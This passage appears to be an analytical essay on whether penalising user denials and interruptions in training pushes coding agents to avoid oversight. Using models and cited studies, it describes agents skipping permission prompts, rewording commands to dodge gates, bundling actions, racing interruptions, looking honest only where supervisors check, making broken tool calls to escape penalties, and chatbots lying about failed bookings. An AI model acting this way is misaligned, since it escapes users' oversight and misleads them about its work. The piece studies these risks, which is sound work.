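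A trainer who penalised every turn with an interruption or pushback would penalise 50.2% of turns, yet a language model gave 87.5% of sessions a success rating of at least 50 out of 100. The missing failures inflate that share, but many of the penalised turns were probably ordinary steps towards a result that the user accepted.

### What an approval is worth

Denials are useful as labels only if approvals mean something different. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users accept 93% of permission prompts. The 3% refusal rate in the company's August 2026 post implies an acceptance rate of 97%. Anthropic doesn't explain the difference, which could come from more careless users, better proposals or a different mix of customers.

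Most commands are safe and routine, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. To find out how closely people read the prompts, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no harm.

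Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. They became less attentive as they went on, refusing about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers refused 6 commands that the classifier let through.

The testers worked in an environment built for the study, with none of their own code at risk, so they may have been less careful than they would be at work. Anthropic also published the result to justify a change to its product. But an experiment by Yan, cited in *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), supports the result. In it, 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions, and a human had explicitly approved most of the actions that went too far.

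Even among respondents who told Wu and colleagues that they carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Those who knew of security or privacy incidents did so more often than those who didn't. The sample excludes people who don't use agents, and respondents reported their own behaviour, but few people would exaggerate their carelessness.

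Harmful actions also get past manual approval in real work. A model graded the harm in sessions that Anthropic's safety pipeline had flagged between May and June 2026. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, on the scale of deleting rows from a production database, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. These rates don't apply to ordinary use because the sessions had already looked suspicious.

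An approved command therefore isn't necessarily a good one. Suppose again that a denial gives a reward of −1 and everything else gives 0. If users refuse a dangerous command 13.6% of the time, its average reward is −0.136. The library installation in the earlier example, which users refused half of the time, averaged −0.5. Training would penalize the unwanted library almost four times as much as the dangerous command.

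### How much a denial reveals about danger

A rough calculation suggests that even when a user refuses a command, the command was probably not dangerous. The calculation is only an illustration, because it combines an assumption with figures from two different groups of people.

Take 1,000 permission prompts and assume that 10 of them are for dangerous commands. At an approval rate of 93%, users deny 70. If they catch dangerous commands as rarely as the paid testers did, they deny 13.6% of the 10, or about 1.4. The other 68.6 denials concern commands that were not dangerous. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a denied command was dangerous is

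$$P(\text{dangerous} \mid \text{denied}) = \frac{P(\text{denied} \mid \text{dangerous})\;P(\text{dangerous})}{P(\text{denied})} = \frac{0.136 \times 0.01}{0.07} \approx 0.019$$

A denial therefore raises the probability that a command is dangerous from 1% to only about 2%. An approval lowers it to 0.93%, since about 8.6 of the 930 approved commands are dangerous.

The assumed 10 dangerous commands matter less than one might think. The denial multiplies the probability of danger by 0.136 / 0.07 ≈ 1.9, and this factor stays the same if the true number is 5 or 20. The other two figures matter more:

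| Approval rate | Dangerous commands that users catch | Probability that a denied command was dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| 93% | 13.6% | 1.9% |
| 97% | 13.6% | 4.5% |
| 93% | All | 14% |

On this assumption, dangerous commands are so rare that even users who denied every one of them would make 60 of their 70 denials for some other reason.

A denial can still be a sound objection to a harmless command. The developer in the billing example refused the new library because the team doesn't accept new ones. The agent should learn this for that project, but the objection may not apply elsewhere. Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115, and found that permission decisions depend on the action's risk and scope, whether it fits the task, how familiar the user is with the agent, and the execution environment. A user might allow a command on a test machine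 and refuse it on a production server, and these decisions look contradictory if the log contains only the command.

A denial also doesn't show how much the user means to refuse. Salerno and colleagues recommend that permission systems distinguish rejecting a single action from rejecting an entire approach. In the billing example, the agent took the denial as an objection to the package, but the developer didn't want any work on dates.

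A refusal may concern only part of a command. *The Compiler May Read It, the Agent May Not* (2026) describes a harness with fixed rules that kept a coding agent away from parts of the developers' research code, and reports 64 denials in seven weeks. In 54 of these, the agent had chained several commands together and only one of them broke a rule. A typical chain changed to a directory, copied files from another machine and listed the result. Only the copying broke a rule, but the harness refused the whole line. The same problem arises when people at a permission prompt can only accept or refuse a whole call, so penalizing a refused call also penalizes the harmless commands in it.

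In the same log, duplicate records of a tool call were removed, but each denied retry counted as a new denial. An agent that retries a refused command four times can therefore add five denials to the data for one objection.

Anthropic has used denials to help find dangerous actions for testing its classifier. It looked for cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user authorised, searching sessions where an employee had denied the action or someone had flagged it later. People then decided which cases belonged in the test set. The final set contained only 52 actions, partly because someone has to capture and label each case.

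### Denials that never enter the log

By June 2026, 62% of Claude Code users had at some point either turned on full auto-approval, which leaves no denials in the log, or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

An agent can have its lowest denial rate where it does the most damage, because auto-approved actions are never denied. Suppose an agent proposes an unwanted library in one of every 50 actions. A developer who reviews each action refuses the library every time, which gives a denial rate of 2%. Another developer uses full auto-approval and removes the library by hand a week later. The second log contains no denials, even though the agent made the same choices and the library was installed.

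Interruptions only partly fill this gap, because an experienced user who could press Escape may not be watching. A session without a denial or an interruption could mean that the agent did well, that nobody was watching, or that the user noticed a problem too late to stop it.

Auto mode removes many of the remaining prompts. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, it began as a research preview on the Team plan. At the time, Claude Code asked for approval of every file write and shell command by default. On 14 August 2026, auto mode became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. It stayed optional at first for enterprise and API customers, but Anthropic planned to make it their default too. In October, Anthropic announced the same default for most other Claude apps on the same three plans. Users who had set a different default kept it.

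Most refusals in such sessions now come from the classifier. At Gusto, a payroll software company that uses auto mode, about 10% of sessions since mid-May included at least one. The classifier's refusals are probably much better evidence of danger than a user's. In Anthropic's tests, it wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls and missed 17% of 52 dangerous ones, though 52 cases are too few to give a precise miss rate. At these rates, if 10 calls in 1,000 are dangerous, as before, it would correctly block 8.3 and wrongly block about 4, so roughly two thirds of its refusals would be correct. If only 1 call in 1,000 is dangerous, that share falls to about 17%.

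But the classifier can't replace the user's judgement about the task. In auto mode, it would never have reviewed the home-made date library, because edits inside the project skip the check. When it does review an action and gets it wrong, it has often misjudged what the user agreed to. In Anthropic's example, a user says "Clean up the PR", and the classifier may treat this as permission to overwrite the history of a shared branch. It usually identifies such an action as dangerous but wrongly infers that the user has consented.

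The remaining user denials come from unusual situations. Some users choose manual approval, perhaps because they are more cautious or work on systems where a mistake could do serious damage. Others see a prompt in auto mode because the classifier has blocked the agent repeatedly, which suggests the session was already going badly. A trainer can't compare the denial rate in either group directly with the 3% or 7% that Anthropic reported, and a model trained only on these denials would learn little about ordinary sessions.

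## Why a penalty can teach an agent to ask less, bundle actions or act before the user can stop it

An agent influences how often users can refuse or stop it. It can pick a command that triggers no permission prompt, combine ten steps into one request, or choose a command that takes five seconds instead of a minute, which leaves less time to interrupt. If denials and interruptions reduce the reward, training favours whichever choice leads to fewer of them, even when the user would have preferred another.

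The small models below assign numbers to these choices. Numbers without a cited source are assumptions, and the models show only which behaviour a given reward favours. Whether a real coding agent would learn that behaviour depends on further conditions, discussed after the theory.

### Asking less

An action is *gated* if it is supposed to have the user's approval before it runs. A gated action that the agent runs without approval is an *unasked action*. In the billing example, installing a library is gated, so running `python -m pip install pendulum` without approval would have been an unasked action.

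Suppose that a completed action is worth $V = 1$, and that a denial or an interruption costs $c = 1$ and also prevents the action. The user denies 7% of requests, which matches the older of Anthropic's two approval rates. The user stops only 3% of unasked actions, since no prompt draws attention to them. The average rewards are

$$\text{asking: } 0.93 \times 1 - 0.07 \times 1 = 0.86$$

$$\text{not asking: } 0.97 \times 1 - 0.03 \times 1 = 0.94$$

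If $d$ is the share of requests that the user denies and $u$ the share of unasked actions that the user stops, the advantage of not asking is $(d-u)(V+c)$, so the agent earns more reward by not asking whenever $u$ is smaller than $d$. The penalty increases this advantage, but the advantage exists without it. If the trainer drops the penalty for denials and keeps the one for interruptions, asking earns 0.93 and not asking earns 0.94, because denied work still earns no reward. If the trainer drops both penalties, asking earns 0.93 and not asking earns 0.97.

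A gap of 0.08 is easy to find in a large log. Every outcome is +1 or −1, so the variance is 4 × 0.93 × 0.07 ≈ 0.260 for asking and 4 × 0.97 × 0.03 ≈ 0.116 for not asking. To detect the gap at 5% significance with 80% power, a trainer would need

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,(0.260 + 0.116)}{0.08^2} \approx 460$$

samples of each choice. Policy gradient training doesn't run a significance test, but the figure indicates how soon the signal stands out from the noise. With only the denial penalty removed, the gap shrinks to 0.01 and the number rises to about 14,000. Removing both penalties brings it back to about 460, since this halves the gap and the spread of the outcomes alike.

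The formula also implies that the incentive to skip the prompt is strongest for the actions that users refuse most often. If users refuse almost no test runs, the agent gains almost nothing by skipping the prompt for them. If users refuse a new library half the time but stop only 3% of installations that start without a prompt, the agent gains (0.50 − 0.03) × 2 = 0.94 by skipping it.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) points out that asking about every action has its own drawbacks, and an agent that no longer asks about harmless commands has improved. The model's reward is flawed because it treats unwanted actions as successes when the user doesn't stop them. If users object to 7% of all actions but stop only 3% when the agent doesn't ask, the other 4% run to the end against the user's wishes, and each receives +1. *Proactive Service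 Agents* (2026) proposes a utility that would count this damage. It subtracts separate terms for interrupting the user, asking questions, faulty execution and loss of privacy. It also treats the user's acceptance as an observation that needs interpreting and that a trainer should not automatically maximise.

### Bundling several actions into one request

Bundling means putting several actions into one tool call or one permission request. Suppose a task consists of ten actions worth 0.1 each. The user objects to each of them with a probability of 5%, independently of the others, and every denial costs 1. If the agent requests them separately and the user denies exactly the ones they object to, it earns on average

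$$10 \times (0.95 \times 0.1 - 0.05 \times 1) = 0.45$$

If the agent puts all ten actions into one request, which the user denies with probability $q$, it earns $(1-q) - q = 1 - 2q$. This is more than 0.45 only if $q$ is below 27.5%.

A reviewer who caught everything would deny every bundle with at least one objectionable action, which is $1 - 0.95^{10}$, or 40%, of them. The bundled request would then earn only 0.20. In this example, bundling therefore raises the agent's reward when the user lets through more than about three in ten of the bundles they had reason to refuse. They might overlook the bad step in a long command, or accept it for the sake of the other nine.

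The penalty does much more damage with bundling than it did with asking. Without it, ten separate requests earn 0.95, and bundling earns more only if users deny fewer than 5% of bundles. With it, the agent risks ten penalties by making ten requests and only one by bundling them. If the penalty were 2 instead of 1, the ten separate requests would average −0.05, and the agent would do better to propose nothing. AI Beat's *the agent learns to dodge* (2026) reports that Composer, a real product, learned a related escape, putting off risky edits by asking clarifying questions.

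It is uncertain how well people review bundled commands. The paid testers in Anthropic's study missed most dangerous commands even when the prompt showed only one command, which suggests that they would miss many in a long chain. Fixed rules are stricter than human reviewers if they refuse a whole chain whenever one part breaks a rule. In that case, the agent can only lose reward by bundling.

Plans are bundles that users do review closely. At the 39% refusal rate for Claude Code's plans, a plan would earn 1 − 2 × 0.39 = 0.22 on average under the rewards assumed here, so a flat penalty could teach an agent to submit fewer plans. Users would then have fewer chances to object before the agent has changed anything.

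The calculation also depends on the user's objections to the actions being independent. If the ten actions are ten files of the same date library, the user objects to all of them or to none. A careful reviewer then denies only 5% of bundles, the bundled request earns 0.90, and the user reads one prompt instead of ten. This kind of bundling helps the user as long as the request clearly shows what it contains.

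### Acting before the user can stop it

If interruptions arrive at a constant rate $\lambda$, the probability that the user stops an action lasting $t$ seconds is

$$P(\text{stopped}) = 1 - e^{-\lambda t}$$

If the user interrupts at a rate of 0.01 per second, they stop a 60-second action 45% of the time and a 5-second action 5% of the time. With a reward of 1 for completion and a penalty of 1 for an interruption, the average reward is 0.10 for the long action and 0.90 for the short one.

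That rate is high. Anthropic's figures for new users, with a median turn of 45 seconds and interruptions in 5% of turns, imply roughly 0.001 interruptions per second. At that lower rate, the user would stop 7% of 60-second actions and 0.6% of 5-second ones. The difference in reward between the two is still 0.12, which is more than the agent gained by not asking.

Some of the habits this teaches are useful, such as running the two relevant tests before the full suite. But even at the lower rate, users would interrupt an eight-minute suite 42% of the time, so the agent could also learn to skip it. The reward is the same whether the agent finds a faster way to check its work or stops checking it.

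Training also favours doing a disputed step early if the reward credits completed steps even when the user stops the agent afterwards. Suppose a task has twelve 5-second steps and the user would object to one of them. At the higher rate, the user has a 5% chance of stopping the agent before that step is complete if it comes first, and a 45% chance if it comes last.

An agent can also make users reluctant to stop it. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) describes two self-driving cars on a narrow road. The passenger in the front car often takes over and brakes, which slows both cars. The car behind learns to follow too closely, because the passenger is then afraid to brake. A coding agent might similarly delete a working module before writing the replacement, so that stopping it halfway would leave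 the user with a broken program. This is speculation, but a penalty on interruptions would reward such behavior if users noticed the danger and held back.

### Safe interruptibility

Researchers studied incentives like these before coding agents were in use. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that can sort boxes indoors for a reward of 0.6 or carry boxes in from outside for a reward of 1. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside then, a person has to shut it down and bring it in, so it gets a reward of 0. These interruptions lower the average reward for carrying boxes to 0.5, so the robot learns to stay indoors, although nobody wanted to change its task.

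They call an agent *safely interruptible* if interruptions during training don't have this lasting effect. In their framework, an interruption temporarily replaces the agent's policy $\pi$ with another policy $\pi_{\text{INT}}$, such as standing still. The agent's actual behaviour is then a mixture:

$$\theta I(s)\,\pi_{\text{INT}}(a \mid s) + \big(1 - \theta I(s)\big)\,\pi(a \mid s)$$

Here $I(s)$ indicates whether someone calls for an interruption in situation $s$, and $\theta$, which has to approach 1 over time, is the probability that the agent obeys it. The agent is safely interruptible if $\pi$ still approaches the best policy for a world without interruptions. Such an agent obeys interruptions but doesn't take them into account when it plans.

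Whether a learning method has this property depends on how it estimates the value of its actions. Q-learning and Sarsa are two classic methods that keep an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the total reward to expect after action $a$ in situation $s$. After each step they move the estimate towards a target:

$$\text{Q-learning: } r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a') \qquad\qquad \text{Sarsa: } r + \gamma\, Q(s', a'_{\text{taken}})$$

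Here $r$ is the reward just received, $s'$ is the next situation and $\gamma$ is a factor that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose the best action in $s'$ is worth 1, a forced stop is worth 0, and people stop the agent there half the time. Sarsa learns that reaching $s'$ is worth 0.5 (ignoring $\gamma$) and starts to avoid it. Q-learning uses the value of the best action even when an interruption prevented it, so it still values $s'$ at 1.

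This difference corresponds to the one between off-policy and on-policy learning. An off-policy method such as Q-learning can learn about one policy from data produced by another, so it can learn about the uninterrupted policy from interrupted behaviour. An on-policy method such as Sarsa learns the value of what the agent actually does, including the interruptions. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible under certain conditions and that Sarsa is not. They also fixed this with a small change to Sarsa, which computes the update target from an action the agent's own policy would have chosen instead of the one the interruption forced.

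The number of possible situations must be finite, the agent must keep trying every action in every one of them, and interruptions must not prevent this exploration. A coding agent can't literally satisfy these conditions because it rarely sees the same files and conversation twice.

Coding agents are also usually trained with policy gradients, and Orseau and Armstrong left open whether such methods could easily be made safe. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) groups policy gradient with Sarsa as unsafe without modification. Policy gradient is unsafe because $R$ in the update formula given earlier is the reward that actually followed. An interruption that cuts off a rewarding task therefore lowers $R$, and with it the probability of the actions that led to the interruption.

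Leike and colleagues used a small grid to test whether agents learn to avoid being interrupted. The agent has to walk through a corridor to a goal worth 50 points, and loses one point per step. One cell in the corridor has a 50% chance of stopping the agent and holding it there until the episode ends after 100 steps, for a total of about −100. The agent can take a slightly longer path to step on a button that disables the interruption. A2C, an on-policy policy gradient method, learned to press the button. Rainbow, an off-policy descendant of Q-learning, did not. However, Rainbow learned to disregard the interruptions only after the researchers changed the program to record the action that the interruption forced on the agent instead of the one the agent had proposed.

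### Agents whose actions someone else changes

*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) generalises the problem to any case where the executed action can differ from the one the agent chose. The standard model of reinforcement learning is a Markov decision process, which specifies the situations, the actions, the rewards, and how each action changes the situation. The paper adds a function $P_A(a \mid \pi, s)$, the probability that action $a$ is executed in situation $s$ when the agent has policy $\pi$. A denial fits this model, since the agent proposes `pip install pendulum` and the harness executes nothing.

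They distinguish two ways an agent can escape such changes. It can steer towards situations where oversight is weaker, for instance by disabling an off switch, or it can choose an action that doesn't trigger the oversight, as a coding agent does when it replaces `pip` with `python -m pip`.

In one experiment, an agent can do a task either in a simulation or in reality. The reward has a flaw that the agent can exploit for one extra point in either setting. If the agent chooses the real task, a supervisor first runs the agent's policy in the simulation. If the agent exploits the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real task, with a 3-point penalty. The table also includes results from a version of the off-switch test.

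| Method | Type | Disables the off switch? | Behaviour with the supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Off-policy | No | Tries to exploit the flaw everywhere, and the supervisor aborts its task |
| Virtual Sarsa (the repaired version) | On-policy | No | The same |
| Empirical Sarsa (the ordinary version) | On-policy | Yes | Chooses the simulation, where nobody intervenes, and exploits the flaw there |
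| Evolution strategies | On-policy | Yes | Behaves correctly in the simulation and exploits the flaw in reality |

Evolution strategies try out many variants of a policy and keep those with the highest total reward. In this test they found the highest-reward policy, which was to look honest only where the supervisor checks. Langlois and Everitt prefer Q-learning and virtual Sarsa despite their lower scores, because agents trained with them exploit the flaw openly, so the overseer can see that the reward is wrong.

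Whether a method learns to interfere with the switch depends on the quantity it maximises, not just on whether it is on-policy. Virtual Sarsa, for example, is on-policy and still leaves the switch alone. The policy gradient used for coding agents works from the total reward that follows an action, so it is probably closest to evolution strategies. Langlois and Everitt didn't test this policy gradient, but the A2C result suggests the same.

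### When the penalty is part of the reward

Off-policy learning gives no protection once denials carry a penalty, because it can disregard how an interruption changes the agent's next action but still learns from the reward. Orseau and Armstrong assume that the reward describes the task correctly and that interruptions are not part of it. A reward of −1 for each denial makes them part of it. Q-learning would then estimate the same averages as before, 0.86 for asking and 0.94 for not asking, so the agent would choose not to ask.

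The way harnesses keep logs weakens the protection even without a penalty. A learning method treats a denied command followed by its rejection message as an ordinary command that had a poor result. Langlois and Everitt note that Q-learning also learns to account for interventions when the data records the action as it was before the intervention changed it.

*RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) trained a robot with an off-policy method that gave an action a reward of −1 if a person intervened immediately after it and 0 otherwise, with no other reward. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) applied this method to a simulated moon lander. The supervisor stopped the lander only when it came down too fast near the ground. The lander learned to stay away from the ground, so the supervisor had no reason to stop it, but it never landed.

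They explain this by looking at how often a policy takes each action in each situation. If $d^\pi(s,a)$ is that frequency and $\phi(s,a)$ the probability of an intervention, the policy's intervention rate is

$$\sum_{s,a} d^\pi(s,a)\,\phi(s,a)$$

Pronovost and colleagues call interventions *informative* if all the policies with the lowest intervention rate perform about equally well at the real task. This is true when a supervisor objects to every action except the best one, because only one policy then has the lowest rate. If the supervisor objects only to certain dangerous moves, many policies share the lowest rate, and the penalty doesn't separate the useful ones from the useless ones. Interventions in the billing example are not informative, because the rounding fix and the unrequested installation both have a denial rate of zero.

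The moon lander had no reward for landing, whereas a coding agent would normally also earn reward for passing tests or finishing the task. That reward would rule out doing nothing forever, but the agent could still earn it by completing the task without asking permission.

### What the argument needs

A penalty can teach an agent to avoid prompts only if the agent has some choice over whether they appear. In Claude Code, allow rules for interpreters such as Python give it that choice outside auto mode. If the harness prompted for every command, the agent couldn't skip the prompt, but it could still bundle several actions into one command. If a sandbox blocked all network access, the agent couldn't download the library by rewording the command. Under full auto-approval, there are no prompts to avoid, and only the incentive to finish quickly remains.

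Agents already look for alternatives where they exist. Salerno and colleagues interviewed one person who refused several of an agent's requests, saw it carry on with a different approach, and could no longer tell whether it respected the boundary. A penalty could reinforce this habit when the other approach doesn't trigger a permission prompt.

The agent must also try the behaviour often enough for training to pick it up. Let $p$ be the probability that it acts without asking. With the rewards from the first model, the average reward is $0.86 + 0.08p$. If the policy sets $p$ through its log-odds, the usual form for a choice between two options, the average push on the log-odds is

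$$0.08\,p\,(1-p)$$

This is 0.02 when $p$ is one half, 0.0008 when $p$ is 1%, and zero when the agent never acts without asking. At 1%, the agent must make about 46,000 decisions to produce the 460 unasked actions from the earlier calculation, and at one in 10,000 it must make about 4.6 million. A company with many users could reach either number, but a small experiment might find no effect because the agent had rarely tried the behaviour.

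The last condition is that no stronger reward pushes the other way. A penalty for unwanted actions that run to completion could do so. In the first model, these were 4% of unasked actions. If each earned $-h$ instead of +1, not asking would average $0.90 - 0.04h$, which falls below the 0.86 average for asking once $h$ exceeds 1. The penalty for an unwanted action would therefore have to be larger than the penalty for a denial, and the trainer would have to find out about the action, which is hard when the user hasn't noticed it.

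A direct reward for good questions could also work. Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025) train agents to ask essential questions, complete tasks and adapt to users' preferences in *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents*. In the first model, a bonus above 0.08 for every request would make asking the better choice, but it would also encourage needless requests.

Many training methods also include a term that penalises the model for moving away from its earlier behaviour. Pronovost and colleagues added such a term to the intervention penalty, and their lander learned to land. For a single choice, the best policy under this combination is proportional to $\pi_0(a)\,e^{R(a)/\omega}$, where $\pi_0$ is the earlier policy, $R(a)$ the average reward of the action and $\omega$ the strength of the term. Suppose the earlier model acts without asking 1% of the time. The reward gap of 0.08 raises this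 to only 2.2% with $\omega = 0.1$, but to 97% with $\omega = 0.01$. The same penalty can look harmless in one training run and change the agent's behaviour almost completely in another.

A smaller penalty weakens the incentives to bundle actions and to avoid asking, but doesn't remove them. *Res-HIL* (2026), which trains robot hands, keeps the penalty small enough not to overwhelm the reward for success and applies it only before the first few interventions of an episode. In the model above, cutting the penalty from 1 to 0.1 would remove most of the incentive to bundle, since bundling would then be worthwhile only at denial rates below 9%. But the advantage of not asking would fall only from 0.08 to 0.044, because most of the remaining advantage comes from the lost work.

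### When better proposals win

An agent can also avoid denials by proposing things that users accept, which is the most natural defence of the penalty. This does happen in robotics. Luo and colleagues report that their method performed on average two to three times as well as the best versions of DAgger, which learns by copying a supervisor's corrections. *GAINS* (2026) found that the share of time under human intervention fell during training for every method it compared, and interprets this as a sign of better task performance.

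In the asking model, suppose the agent improves so much that users object half as often. Users then deny 3.5% of its requests, and it earns 0.93 by asking, a gain of 0.07. The original agent could gain slightly more, 0.08, by not asking. If the improved agent also stops asking, and users stop 1.5% of its actions, it earns 0.97. The improved agent therefore still gains 0.04 by avoiding prompts, half as much as the original agent.

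The incentive disappears only if users stop actions the agent takes without asking at least as often as they would have denied permission for them. Luo and colleagues say their method similarly requires people to be more likely to intervene when the robot does something bad. In their simulations, a good supervisor intervenes about 95% of the time when an action is clearly worse than the alternative. *Prioritized Experience-based Reinforcement Learning with Human Guidance for Autonomous Driving* (2021) makes the stronger assumption that people intervene only when the car behaves badly.

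Coding agents rarely have such supervisors, since their users often don't watch each step and also interrupt for reasons other than a fault. Late reactions make it harder to learn from a penalty. When Pronovost and colleagues delayed the interventions by a fixed number of steps, the method that relied on the penalty alone performed worse, because it could no longer identify which action had caused them. They used only simulated supervisors, so the size of the effect with real people is unknown.

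The agent also has to work out a better proposal. If the project's documentation says that the team takes no new libraries, training can teach the agent to read it and comply. If only the developer knows the rule, the agent can't propose anything better without asking first, whereas switching to `python -m pip` works in any project with the right permission. I expect the penalty to improve proposals mainly where the agent can predict users' objections from the files and instructions it sees, and where the harness leaves no easy way around the prompt.

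*Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) found that users were significantly less willing to grant permissions after an agent had made a mistake. An agent that makes fewer mistakes should therefore get fewer denials later, which adds to the benefit of making better proposals. But denials can also fall because users are tired of reading prompts.

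## What training on user reactions has done so far

The models in the previous section predict that a coding agent will ask for permission less often if denials and interruptions lower its reward. In the clearest case from a real product, Cursor's Composer instead learned to ask questions when it should have edited code, because bad edits lowered its reward and questions had no effect on it. Other evidence comes from chatbots trained on their users' ratings and from experiments in which agents lose reward for asking too much.

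### Composer's broken tool calls

Jackson and colleagues at first discarded every training example that contained an invalid tool call. Composer then learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because those attempts never received a negative reward.

The update formula given earlier suggests how this could happen. A discarded example causes no update, so it has the same effect as an example with average reward. Suppose success earns 1, failure earns −1, and the average over all tasks is 0.2. On a task that Composer solves 20% of the time, a genuine attempt earns −0.6 on average, which is below 0.2, so training makes genuine attempts less likely and broken calls more likely. On a task that Composer solves 90% of the time, a genuine attempt earns 0.8 on average, so training reinforces it. The numbers are assumptions, but the example shows why broken calls would appear mainly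 on hard tasks.

Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken calls as negative examples, but the penalty has to be large enough. In this example, a broken call that earned −0.5 would still score higher than a genuine attempt that earned −0.6.

The same loophole could appear if a trainer discards every session containing a refusal that came from a fixed rule or a classifier, because the agent could then escape a bad reward by provoking such a refusal. Removing only the penalty for the refusal and keeping the rest of the session would be safer.

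### Questions in place of edits

Composer also learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because the edit-based part of its reward could not penalise code it had not written. Jackson and colleagues want it to ask when a prompt is ambiguous, but its editing rate fell steeply, so they changed the reward function to stabilise the rate.

Such a fall should normally stop by itself, because once the agent has given up its riskiest edits, the remaining ones should earn more reward than asking a question. Jackson and colleagues say that a quirk in their reward function kept the incentive from ever reversing, but they don't describe the quirk.

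Turns without an edit may have carried no weight in training, like the discarded tool calls. Suppose Composer makes three kinds of edit equally often, and users keep 95%, 85% and 60% of them. The average is 80%, so training makes the third kind rarer because it is below average. Once the third kind is gone, the average rises to 90%, and the second kind is below average too. Composer would end up editing only when it was almost certain to succeed. A fixed score for questions would prevent this. If a kept edit earned 1, a rejected edit 0 and a question 0.7, the first two kinds of edit would still score higher on average than a question.

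Composer's reward could penalise an edit but not a question, so training moved the agent from acting to asking. The fear with a penalty on denials is that training would move the agent from asking to acting, because a permission request can lose reward and an unnoticed action can't.

In both cases the agent shifts towards actions that the reward doesn't score, provided that the scored actions do worse than having no score. A trainer can therefore predict how behavior will change by listing the agent's options at a given point and checking which can lose reward. If denials and bad edits are both penalized, asking questions is the obvious way to avoid both penalties. If questions are penalized too, the agent might do nothing useful, or act in ways that the user is unlikely to notice.

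Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking (raising the measured reward through behaviour the designers did not want) is less likely to go undetected in live use. A model that cheats in a simulation simply gets a higher score, whereas real users complain when their work doesn't get done, and each complaint works like a bug report. This is plausible for an agent that keeps asking questions, since the user has to answer them, but less plausible for one that installs a library without permission, because the user may never find out. Cursor says it discovered even the repeated questions through its monitoring. Monitoring the editing rate alone would not reveal a fall in permission requests.

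### Batching fell when only the task counted

Reinforcement learning doesn't automatically teach an agent to bundle its actions. Chen, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Interactive LLM Agents*, trained an agent in AppWorld, a benchmark with nine simulated consumer apps, such as email, payments and music. The agent operated the apps by writing Python code, and it saw the result of each piece of code before writing the next. Its reward was the fraction of a task's automated tests that it passed, and didn't depend on the number of steps or on anyone's reaction.

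At first the agent sometimes submitted several blocks of code at once without checking whether each one worked. The rate of such batches fell from 0.080 to 0.013 per turn. The total amount of code fell by only about a tenth, so the agent had mostly spread similar work over more steps, even though training limited each attempt to 40 interactions, which favored using fewer steps.

Batching was a poor way to do the tasks. In one task, the agent had to send payment reminders to the user's roommates. The untrained model guessed who the roommates were, submitted several blocks together and reminded the wrong people. The trained model looked up the roommates first and used the answer in its next step. The success rate on the normal test set rose from 39% before training to 71% after.

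AppWorld has no user who confirms or refuses an action, as Chen and colleagues point out, so the experiment can't show what a penalty on denials would do. In AppWorld, bundling actions avoids no penalties and takes away the agent's chance to correct its mistakes. If denials were penalized, a coding agent's reward would depend on both the penalties it avoided by bundling and the mistakes it could no longer correct. The agent would gain most from bundling routine steps whose results it can predict, because it would lose little by not seeing those results one at a time.

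In the same experiment, the agent also became about three times less likely to give up after a failed call to an app. This is useful when the call failed because of a missing password. But a coding agent receives a denial in much the same form as an error, so an agent trained to keep trying after errors might also keep trying after denials, even if its reward never included any. Chen and colleagues did not test this.

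### Chatbots that learned from their users' ratings

Before companies described training coding agents on user reactions, researchers had studied this kind of training with simulated chatbot users. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model, on simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. They wrote 28 kinds of scenario and generated about 128,000 opening situations. The simulated users asked for help with personal problems or bookings, wanted advice on risky choices, or discussed politics. In each round, the model talked to the users, and the researchers trained it on the conversations with especially good or bad ratings.

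The model behaved well in almost all scenarios at first, but learned harmful behaviour within a few rounds. It encouraged drug use when the simulated user rewarded encouragement, and agreed with political views however extreme they were. In a version of the personal-problem scenario where only 2% of users rewarded harmful advice, the model learned to recognise these users from their descriptions and gave the others appropriate advice.

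The booking scenario is closest to the work of a coding agent. The model calls a booking tool, the tool returns an error, and the user can't see the call. Users tended to give bad ratings when the model reported the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. The group then used another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This stopped the lies, but the model learned to avoid bad ratings by talking users out of booking at all, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

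A coding agent might similarly learn to ask for approval only from users who read permission prompts carefully. This is speculation, because Williams and colleagues studied conversations of only one or two turns, with no real users or coding tasks. When they tried conversations of up to ten steps, training became unstable and did not produce significantly more harm than with the short ones.

Since then, two companies have reported side effects with real users. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used heart reactions from Meta AI users. Only about 0.1% of messages received a heart, so they trained a reward model to predict hearts. They added its prediction, with different weights, to separate rewards for helpfulness and safety, and compared the resulting models on at least a million prompts each.

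| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts | Responses containing "bye" | Follow-up questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | 0.72% | Baseline |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 2.0% | About half as many |
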